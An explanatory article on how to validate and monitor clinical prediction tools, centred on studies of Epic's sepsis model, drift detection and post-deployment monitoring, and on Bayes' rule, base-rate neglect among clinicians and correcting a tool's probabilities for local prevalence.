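Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic record systems, released a model that gives each inpatient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

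Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and about 12% of those involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%). Flagging 18% of hospitalizations at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the cases the model caught, so its alerts probably added little in most of the others.

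Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUROC of 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. That range was 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* puts the bottom of the range at 0.77, and *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 0.73.

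Much of the dispute concerned what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, told IHPI that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and a case that every clinician overlooked would not have counted as sepsis. The Michigan team used either the CDC's surveillance criteria or diagnostic codes together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

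Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that Michigan had set a low threshold and so would expect more false alarms. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The threshold argument is weak because Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and a higher one would have missed more than the 1,709 cases that Michigan's missed. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold. The South Carolina result is harder to dismiss because it concerns deaths, which the Michigan study did not measure, but deaths can fall for reasons unrelated to an alert.

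In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 hospitalizations to look for the shortcut. They calculated the AUROC three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. It was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only the scores from before the first sign that doctors were treating or testing for sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

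In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered something relevant before the patient met the criteria. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects some of the model's data encode the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The results by type of order fit this explanation, since cutting off the scores at the first blood culture reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while cutting them off at the first intravenous fluids left it at 0.61. Scores from early in a stay also have fewer laboratory results behind them, which could explain part of the fall. Either way, the model was of little use to a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

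### How the time window changes the verdict

If a model raises an alarm on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Friday, the alarm may count as correct or false, depending on the time window the evaluator chooses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two windows, using the same alarms. The study covered 145,885 encounters that began in two county emergency departments in Houston, and the model raised an alarm in 7,183 of them. In 2,253 of those, the patient had sepsis at some point in the encounter, a positive predictive value of 31.4%. Counting only the 550 patients who developed sepsis within six hours after the alarm lowers the value to 7.6%. In half of the 2,253 cases, the alarm came after the sepsis had begun.

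The sensitivity also fell, from 41.5% to 14.7%, but this figure is less reliable. Both calculations count all 3,180 sepsis cases without an alarm as missed, but the six-hour version counts the 1,703 patients who had an alarm and sepsis outside the window as patients without sepsis. If they stay in the sepsis group, the alarm came in time in 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10%. An evaluator has to apply the same time limit to flagged and unflagged patients so that both rows of the table define sepsis the same way.

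Another choice is whether to count patients or predictions. A model that updates its score every 15 minutes may produce hundreds of scores for one patient, and most studies keep only the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when counted by patient, with about 6 false alarms for each true one. It was 0.62 when counted by prediction with an eight-hour window, with 24 false alarms for each true one.

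One reason for the gap is that the patient-level method gives patients with and without sepsis unequal chances to trigger an alarm. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For the others, they took the highest score of the whole stay, which typically lasted under five hours. An alarm that went off at random in 1% of hours would flag about 8% of patients over eight hours and 5% over five, so it would appear somewhat predictive. The patient-level method also ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis set off before the eight-hour window.

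Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires so that staff get fewer alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later alert that would have mattered.

The table shows how many alarms staff would have to check to find one case of sepsis. Its last rows come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the second version.

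| Study | Version | Sepsis must occur | Alarms per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, Michigan, 2021 | 1 | At any later time in the stay | 8 |
| Same | 1 | Within 4 hours | 109 |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | 1 | At any time in the encounter | 3 |
| Same | 1 | Within 6 hours | 13 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, by prediction | 2 | Within 8 hours | 25 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems, 2026 | 2 | At any later time in the stay | 4 to 8 |
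| Same | 2 | Within 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| Same | 2 | Within 4 hours | 24 to 69 |

The right window for counting an alarm as correct depends on what the alarm is for. An alarm two days before sepsis is a success if its purpose is to put the patient on a watchlist. But if it calls a nurse to the bedside at once, the nurse will find nothing that day, and may stop responding to the alarm after enough such visits.

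### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It no longer relies on antibiotic orders the way the first did, and Epic can tune it to each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, but more than 100 organizations still had the original.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the first version did.

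The results still varied a good deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cutoff of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied its cutoff from another could end up with far more alarms, or far more missed cases, than it planned for. The model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of a large referral hospital, where patients are more complicated and more of them develop sepsis after admission. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients.

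The 60% sensitivity needs correcting because it leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the study excluded patients who became septic during that time. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. If the tool catches 60% of the remaining 69.9%, it catches about 42% of all cases. Such exclusions may be reasonable, but the hospital still treats these patients, so evaluators should always recalculate the sensitivity with them included.

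Dutta and colleagues repeated the test for clinicians' suspicion and found that, under Sepsis-3, discarding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic made no difference. This result offers little reassurance, because their version of Sepsis-3 dates the onset to the culture or the antibiotic, so the main analysis had largely discarded those scores already. When they discarded scores from after the first lactate order, which is not part of that definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

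### Running a local test

Youssef and colleagues argue that success at one outside hospital, or even several, cannot show that a model will work at another. Two hospitals with similar patients may still differ in equipment and routines, and nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are. They recommend testing the model at each site before use and regularly afterwards. This is sound advice for a large hospital, but a small one may see too few cases to learn much alone and will have to pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

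The evaluator should begin by asking the supplier which hospitals, years, devices and patients the training data came from, how common the disease was among those patients, how the developers defined it, and which patients they excluded. The answers show where to look for problems. For example, Ostermayer and colleagues worked with patients who were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, a population they considered very different from the one used to develop the model.

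Next, the hospital has to write down the outcome definition before seeing the results, including the moment of onset, the time window and the exclusions. Anyone who chooses these afterwards can pick the combination that makes the tool look best, and the sepsis studies show how wide the choice is. Doctors should also read a sample of records to check that the computer's version of the definition finds the right patients. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records, which is enough to expose a major programming error but not to estimate how often the computer labels patients wrongly.

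The tool then runs silently, scoring live data while the hospital stores the scores without showing them to staff. A silent run is better than a replay of old records because it also shows whether the data arrive in time. A laboratory result time-stamped 8:00 may not have reached the tool until 9:30. If the supplier tunes the model to local data, the test patients must come from a different period than the tuning data. Dutta and colleagues trained on encounters from early 2023 and tested on those from March to August 2024. The hospital has to deploy the same version that passed the test.

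How precisely a hospital can measure the tool's sensitivity depends on the number of patients with the disease, not on the total number tested. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 25 cases, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. At a prevalence of 3%, finding 100 cases takes about 3,300 patients. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months but only 31 cases under the CDC definition, so together they would need about a year and a half to reach 100.

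A confidence interval can be narrow even when cases are scarce. The same study had only one case of sepsis among 1,397 obstetric admissions. The AUROC for this group was 0.04 (interval 0.03 to 0.05) under the CDC definition and 0.80 (interval 0.78 to 0.81) under Sepsis-3. Both intervals are narrow because the researchers calculated them by resampling the same patients, and resampling a single case cannot show how much other cases might differ from it.

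With enough cases, the evaluator can break the results down by site, ward, device, age, sex and ethnic group. At a cutoff of 25, the sepsis model in the study by Tuttle and colleagues had a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 99% in patients under 34, so it missed about two-thirds of the cases in that group. In patients over 69, the sensitivity was 67% and the specificity 68%, so nearly a third of those without sepsis set off an alarm. The overall specificity of 88% describes neither group well. For an image reader, the breakdown should include the scanner model and its software version.

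Before the first score comes in, the hospital should also write down which results would make it reject the tool and which would make it switch the tool off later. Once a tool is running, money and reputations are at stake, and people can easily explain away a disappointing result. The rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the expected sensitivity is 60% and the hospital will stop using the tool if it catches fewer than half of the cases in any quarter. With 50 cases a quarter, a tool that still has 60% sensitivity has about a 6% chance of failing each quarter, and more than a one in three chance of failing at least once in two years. With 200 cases a quarter, the chance of failing each quarter is about 0.2%. A small hospital might therefore require two bad quarters in a row, or judge a whole year at once.

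Passing shows that a tool can identify patients, but not that using it improves their health. The usual way to test that is a randomised trial. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, consider conventional trials a poor fit because the trials are slow and have a fixed design, while the algorithms keep changing.

### What to watch after the tool goes live

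The simplest way to monitor the tool is to repeat the local test. Guan and colleagues' rule is to raise a warning when current performance falls below the validation result by more than a margin chosen in advance. The choice of performance measure matters because some measures can stay steady while others deteriorate.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers about 190,000 cases at a German community hospital and 181,000 at a German heart and diabetes centre. The researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on earlier years at each hospital and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the models. For kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis,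 but not for kidney injury. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic, and the models' usefulness did not change significantly in an analysis that weighed true alarms against false ones.

The shift in calibration was real but apparently harmless at the thresholds the researchers considered, though it might matter more to a doctor who reads the probability itself. One limit of the study is that employees of a health software company took part and were testing their own models. Another is that the sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which don't record when the illness began, so an alarm on the last day counted as much as one on the first. Calibration can also worsen in kidney injury models. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven such models in which calibration deteriorated while the ranking of patients held up, a change that a hospital monitoring only the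 AUROC would miss.

The share of patients who trigger an alert is also useful and is available the same day. The German study mentions a hospital where a sepsis model's alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic and staff had to switch the model off. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alert volumes before and during the pandemic with nurses' reports of too many alerts. Such complaints are easy to collect and may arrive before any statistical report.

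Language models need a slightly different check, because the supplier may change the model without the hospital noticing. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 changed its answers to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. A hospital can measure that variation by giving the model a fixed set of cases twice on the same day, then repeat the cases each month. Only disagreement above the same-day level suggests that the model has changed.

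### Drift tests that need no outcomes

Outcomes can take weeks to establish, so researchers have developed tests that compare only the tool's inputs or outputs between two periods. One of these, maximum mean discrepancy, starts with a measure of how similar two patients are, which is 1 if their data are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. It then combines three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old group) + (average similarity within the new group) − 2 × (average similarity between an old and a new patient)

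If the two groups come from the same population, new patients resemble old ones about as much as the old ones resemble each other, and the result is about zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group and 0.45 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30. To judge whether this is more than chance, a computer shuffles the patients between the groups many times and recalculates the result each time. If hardly any shuffles give a value as high as 0.30, the populations probably differ. The test can detect a change in how findings occur together even when each finding looks normal by itself, but it doesn't show which finding is responsible.

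Black-box shift estimation uses only the tool's outputs and estimates the new prevalence. If a tool has two outputs, flag and no flag, the share of patients it flags is

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

which can be solved for the prevalence:

prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The tool at Anna's practice had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and flagged 108 of 1,000 patients. The estimated prevalence is (0.108 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 1%, which is correct and required no leg scans.

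The method assumes that only the prevalence has changed. If specificity had fallen to 80%, the tool would have flagged 207 of the 1,000, and the formula would give a prevalence of (0.207 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or about 13%. The practice would conclude that blood clots had become common, when the tool was wrongly flagging more healthy legs. A small sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses is enough to reveal an error this large.

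Drift tests also raise false alarms. A hospital that tests 50 separate inputs every week at the usual 5% significance level will average 2.5 false alarms a week, and will have at least one in 92% of weeks. With a stricter level of 0.1% for each input, about one week in 20 would have a false alarm. Large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 20,000 patients a month and a standard deviation of 20 years, a rise in average age from 55 to 55.5 would be significant at the 5% level, though it would hardly affect any tool. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how large a change has to be before someone investigates.

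But these tests can miss the most harmful changes. If a new guideline redefines sepsis, or a new treatment makes a once-dangerous finding harmless, the tool's inputs and outputs may look the same as before. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for tests that control the rate of false alarms and need only a few confirmed outcomes. This seems a sensible compromise, since the drift tests can run every week while doctors review a small random sample of records, plus extra ones when a test raises an alarm. The sample has to include patients the tool didn't flag, or it can't reveal missed cases.

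### Late outcomes, and alarms that change them

Monitoring with real outcomes can mislead if the results are compiled too soon. In the four health systems that tested the new sepsis model, patients with sepsis typically stayed 6 to 11 days, while the others stayed about a day or less. A report on June's admissions compiled on 1 July from completed stays will leave out many of the septic patients because they are still in the hospital, so the base rate and the positive predictive value will both look too low. Hospitals can avoid this by waiting until nearly everyone admitted in June has left the hospital, or by following each patient for the same fixed time.

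A harder problem is that the more cases staff prevent by responding to alarms, the less accurate the tool appears. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become septic without help. Nurses act on the alarms and prevent 20 of those cases. The records now show 10 cases among 100 alarms, so the positive predictive value appears to be 10%, although 30 of the alarms were correct. If a developer then retrains the model on these records, it may learn that similar patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

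An alert can also make a false alarm look correct. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and that patient then meets the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 study that this could have inflated their results, because the alerts were live. They found that the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new model arrived, which is some reassurance. But prevented cases and wrongly added ones could cancel out in the total. The new model also replaced an older one that already produced alerts, so this comparison would not show the effect of having alerts at all.

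A silent run before launch avoids both distortions, which is a strong reason to do one. After launch, the cleanest method is to withhold a random share of alerts and compare the patients whose alerts were withheld with those whose alerts were shown. An ethics committee would have to approve this, and should only do so if nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. Where that isn't possible, the hospital can record what staff did after each alert and separately examine the patients whose care didn't change. This comparison is weaker because staff tend to ignore alerts about patients who look well.

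### What regulators expect

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. According to a summary by Onix-Systems, a software company, the FDA expects testing to use data from sites that took no part in development, a documented reference standard and an analysis plan fixed beforehand, with results reported by subgroup. The draft also covers monitoring after launch. Recommendations in FDA guidance are not legally binding, and a draft may change, so a hospital that wants to cite this one in a contract should check whether a final version has replaced it.

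Practice has lagged behind these expectations. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. The guidance doesn't cover software that is exempt from the device rules, which includes some diagnostic aids for doctors. A hospital can still make monitoring a condition of purchase. The contract can require the supplier to announce every change to the model, give the hospital access to the stored scores, and let the hospital switch the tool off when its own stopping rule is met.

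## Turning a tool's output into the probability that this patient is ill

A local test measures how often a tool flags a hospital's ill patients and how often it flags its well ones. A doctor with a flagged patient needs a different figure, the chance that this patient is ill. To calculate it, the doctor must combine those two rates with the base rate, using Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule in odds and in counts

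Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is therefore odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. In odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds of disease after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is in ill patients than in well ones. When the tool raises a flag, it equals sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). When the tool raises no flag, it equals (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, and no flag has one of about 0.11.

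If a patient has a 5% chance of disease before the tool runs, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. A flag raises the odds to 0.474. Dividing the new odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability of 0.474 ÷ 1.474, or 32%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 such patients, 500 are ill, and the tool flags 450 of them. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 who are well, so 450 of the 1,400 flagged patients (32%) are ill. The table repeats the count for the same tool at three prevalences that might be found in a specialist clinic, an emergency department and a screening programme.

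| Prevalence | Ill patients flagged, of 10,000 tested | Well patients flagged | Chance of disease if flagged | Chance of disease if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 79% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4% | 0.06% |

When a disease is rare, specificity affects the positive predictive value far more than sensitivity does. At a prevalence of 0.5%, raising sensitivity to 100% would lift the predictive value only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while raising specificity to 99% would lift it to 31%.

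### Why an enriched test set hides the problem

Developers often test a tool on a set with a much higher proportion of ill patients than any clinic would see, because finding 500 ill patients at a prevalence of 0.5% would mean testing about 100,000 people. Suppose they use 500 ill patients and 500 well ones, and the tool flags 450 of the ill and 50 of the well. In this test set, 90% of the patients it flags are ill, but in the screening programme, where prevalence is 0.5%, only about 4% will be.

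The sensitivity and specificity from such a set can still be correct, because sensitivity is measured only in ill patients and specificity only in well patients. But the predictive value depends on the mix the developers chose. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. This tool correctly classifies 90% of patients in every row of the table, and at a prevalence of 0.5%, a tool that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 99.5%. The share of ill patients in the test set is therefore one of the first things an evaluator should check in a report. If it differs from the hospital's share, the evaluator should discard the published predictive value and recalculate it.

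With ordinary laboratory tests, too, the chance that a positive result is right depends on how common the disease is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) quotes figures from Germany's public health institute for a rapid COVID-19 test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The share of positive results that were right was 2% when 5 people in 10,000 were infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 were.

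### How clinicians do on these problems

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked a group of doctors and medical students how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 others test positive, so the answer is about 2%. The question did not state the test's sensitivity, but the answer can't be above 2% even if the test catches everyone who is ill. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the group answered 2% and 45% answered 95%.

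Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982) studied how doctors interpret a mammogram. The Association for Psychological Science gives his figures as a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. The chance of cancer after a positive result is then about 8%, but about 95 in 100 doctors put it at around 75%. This is close to the sensitivity, which suggests that they mistook the sensitivity for the predictive value.

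Doctors tested later did little better. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the 1978 question in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014). Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of 61 people got it right, including 6 of 25 senior doctors, and that the most common answer was still 95%. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies and found that between 0% and 61% of participants answered such questions correctly. Most errors after a positive result were overestimates. In one study, 56% of participants thought disease was more likely after a negative result than before it.

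These questions supply the base rate, so they can't show whether clinicians know it. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) described four ordinary patients to 553 US primary care practitioners, mostly doctors, and asked them to estimate the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates, followed in brackets by the range that the research evidence supports.

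| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

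Morgan and colleagues compared each person's estimates before and after the test to work out the likelihood ratio that person had in effect applied. For a positive urine culture, the median was 9, which matches the evidence. The practitioners gave the test the right weight but started from a base rate at least 20 times too high. For a positive exercise test, they started too high and also applied a ratio of 21, when the true one is between 2 and 2.7. Only some of this is base-rate neglect in the strict sense, which calls for teaching doctors why base rates matter. Doctors who already use a base rate, but the wrong one, need the correct number.

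Half of the participants were still in training, but a later study of 414 family doctors in Istanbul, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, used a similar design and found overestimates in all six scenarios.

Experience doesn't reliably prevent base-rate neglect. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 surgeons, most of them with over 15 years in practice. In one case, a patient with a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid (a small bone in the wrist) had a positive CT scan. The scan's sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 75%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.4 and raises the probability of a fracture to about 15%. Only 11% of the surgeons chose the answer with that figure, and 35% chose to rely wholly or mainly on the scan. The remaining 54%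 chose an answer stating that a positive scan makes a fracture more likely but not certain, which is also true, so the 11% probably understates how many surgeons had the right idea.

The same surgeons also gave too much weight to a negative result. In another case, they were 99% sure that a patient's bone was dying, and a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity came back negative. That result lowers the odds of bone death from 99:1 to about 5.2:1, which is still a probability of 84%. Only 28% of the surgeons chose "high probability". A clinician who neglects base rates will therefore dismiss some serious illnesses as well as overreact to false alarms.

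Many wrong answers are also given confidently. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems to 30 doctors and 56 students and scored each answer from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). The doctors averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 19 specialists and senior doctors did better than the 11 junior doctors (−0.15 compared with −1.24), but both groups were small.

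### Counting people instead of percentages

The wording of a problem strongly affects how well doctors estimate this probability. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 experienced doctors estimated the chance of bowel cancer after a positive screening test. The disease affected 0.3% of the people screened, and the test detected 50% of the cancers but also gave a positive result in 3% of people without one. The 24 doctors who saw these percentages gave estimates ranging from 1% to 99%. The other 24 saw the same information as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single starting group. Of every 10,000 people, 30 have cancer and 15 of them test positive, as do about 300 of the 9,970 without cancer. The correct answer is therefore 15 out of 315, or about 5%, and 16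 of the 24 doctors who saw the counts found it.

Training doctors to translate percentages into counts, known as natural frequencies, also seems to work. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could solve a mammogram problem given in percentages, and 87% could after the training. All five studies of natural frequencies in the review by Whiting and colleagues also favoured them.

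Researchers disagree about why counts help. Some argue that human minds evolved to learn from counts of events, and others that counts make it easier to see that the ill people who test positive are a subset of everyone who tests positive. Johnson and Tubau point out that both sides accept a more practical explanation, that counts leave less arithmetic to do. The 15 and the 300 already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it.

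This works only if all the counts come from the same starting group. A label reading "flags 90 of 100 ill patients and 10 of 100 well patients" uses whole numbers but omits the base rate, so it will probably help little more than percentages do. A better label for the tool at Anna's practice would be "of every 108 patients flagged here, about 9 have a clot". Even with a good label, many people still get the answer wrong. Johnson and Tubau describe success rates on well-presented problems as variable and generally unimpressive, with about half of participants correct in one well-known set.

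### Word problems and real patients

Doctors at work rarely receive a prevalence and a false positive rate, but they have their own sense of which diseases are common, and they may use it even if they can't do the algebra. Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, tested this on 68 junior hospital doctors in Chicago. The doctors read five ambiguous cases, rated how likely each possible diagnosis was, and only then estimated how common each disease was on their own wards.

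If doctors use their own base rates, those who think a disease is more common should also rate it as a more likely diagnosis. This was true in 21 of 27 comparisons. Most of the individual links were not statistically significant, but together they were. Rottman and colleagues had expected a small effect, because the symptoms in each case were also very informative. They could not tell whether the doctors gave their base rates enough weight.

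The doctors' estimates of the base rates were only moderately accurate and did not improve over three years of training. On average, they thought that 0.57% of patients on the wards had appendicitis, when the billing records showed 0.10%. In another case-based experiment, *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) added typical symptoms that did not help to distinguish the disease from its alternatives. Such symptoms have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they should not change the estimated probability of the disease, but they nearly tripled the odds that a doctor would diagnose it.

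The objection is therefore partly right, because doctors do use base rates when cases are realistic. But when Morgan and colleagues let practitioners use their own estimates of the base rate, those estimates were far too high. Giving doctors the local base rate may help more than a lecture on Bayes' rule. In *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis*, 25 intensive care doctors overestimated how common a fungal pneumonia was by 16 percentage points. After seeing the study's results, they overestimated it by 2, and their estimates of the probability of disease after a positive test also improved. They had just seen the answers, so the study can't show how long the improvement lasts.

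### Correcting a tool's probabilities for a new base rate

If a tool prints a probability instead of a flag, a hospital has to take out the base rate built into that figure, usually the one in the training data, and put in its own:

corrected odds = tool's odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

Suppose a tool trained at a prevalence of 20% estimates a patient's chance of disease at 60%, and the clinic's prevalence is 2%. The tool's estimate converts to odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. The prevalence odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 in the training data and 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0204 in the clinic. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.0204 ÷ 0.25 = 0.122, which is a probability of about 11%.

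The formula works because the tool's odds are the old prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, or 6, which means this patient's findings are 6 times as common in ill patients as in well ones. Suppose 6% of ill patients and 1% of well patients have these findings. In 10,000 patients at the old prevalence, 120 ill and 80 well patients have them, so 60% of the patients with these findings are ill. At the new prevalence, 12 ill and 98 well patients have them, so 11% are ill.

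The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, but any cutoff has to move. A clinic that wants to act when the true risk is 10% should act when this tool's uncorrected output reaches about 58%.

The "old prevalence" has to be the one built into the tool's probabilities, which may not match the prevalence at any real hospital. If the developers trained the tool on equal numbers of ill and well patients and never adjusted it, the old odds are 1. An output of 60% then means a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the corrected probability at the clinic is 3% instead of 11%. The hospital has to ask the supplier which prevalence applies. The formula also works only if the tool's probabilities were accurate at the old prevalence.

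### Estimating the new prevalence without diagnoses

A hospital may not know its own prevalence yet. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues published a way to estimate it from the tool's outputs alone. It relies on the fact that if a group's probabilities are accurate, their average equals the share of the group who are ill. The procedure starts with the old prevalence and repeats three steps:

1. Correct every patient's probability using the current estimate of the prevalence.
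2. Average the corrected probabilities.
3. Use that average as the new estimate, and stop when it no longer changes.

At Anna's practice, the tool flagged 108 of 1,000 patients. In the hospital where the tool came from, the chance of a clot was 50% with a flag and 1.2% without one. Averaging these probabilities over the practice's patients gives a first estimate of prevalence, 6.5%. Correcting the probabilities to that prevalence and averaging again gives 4.8%, and the next round gives 3.9%. After a few dozen rounds, the estimate settles at the true prevalence of 1%.

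When a tool has only two possible outputs, this method gives the same answer as the formula based on the share of patients flagged, but it can also use finer probabilities. Both methods are imprecise when a disease is rare, because nearly all the flags are false and their number varies by chance. With 1,000 patients, the 95% margin of error for Anna's practice is about 2.4 percentage points, so a true prevalence of 1% could produce an estimate as high as 3.4%. The practice would then put the chance of a clot after a flag at 24%, when it is 8%. Confirmed diagnoses for the same 1,000 patients would give a margin of about 0.6 points. A small clinic is usually better off using confirmed diagnoses or published figures for similar clinics.

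### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that ill patients are similar in the old and new places, and that well patients are too, but often they aren't. A tool's sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients it is used on, and its specificity depends on what other conditions the patients without the disease have. Researchers call this a spectrum effect.

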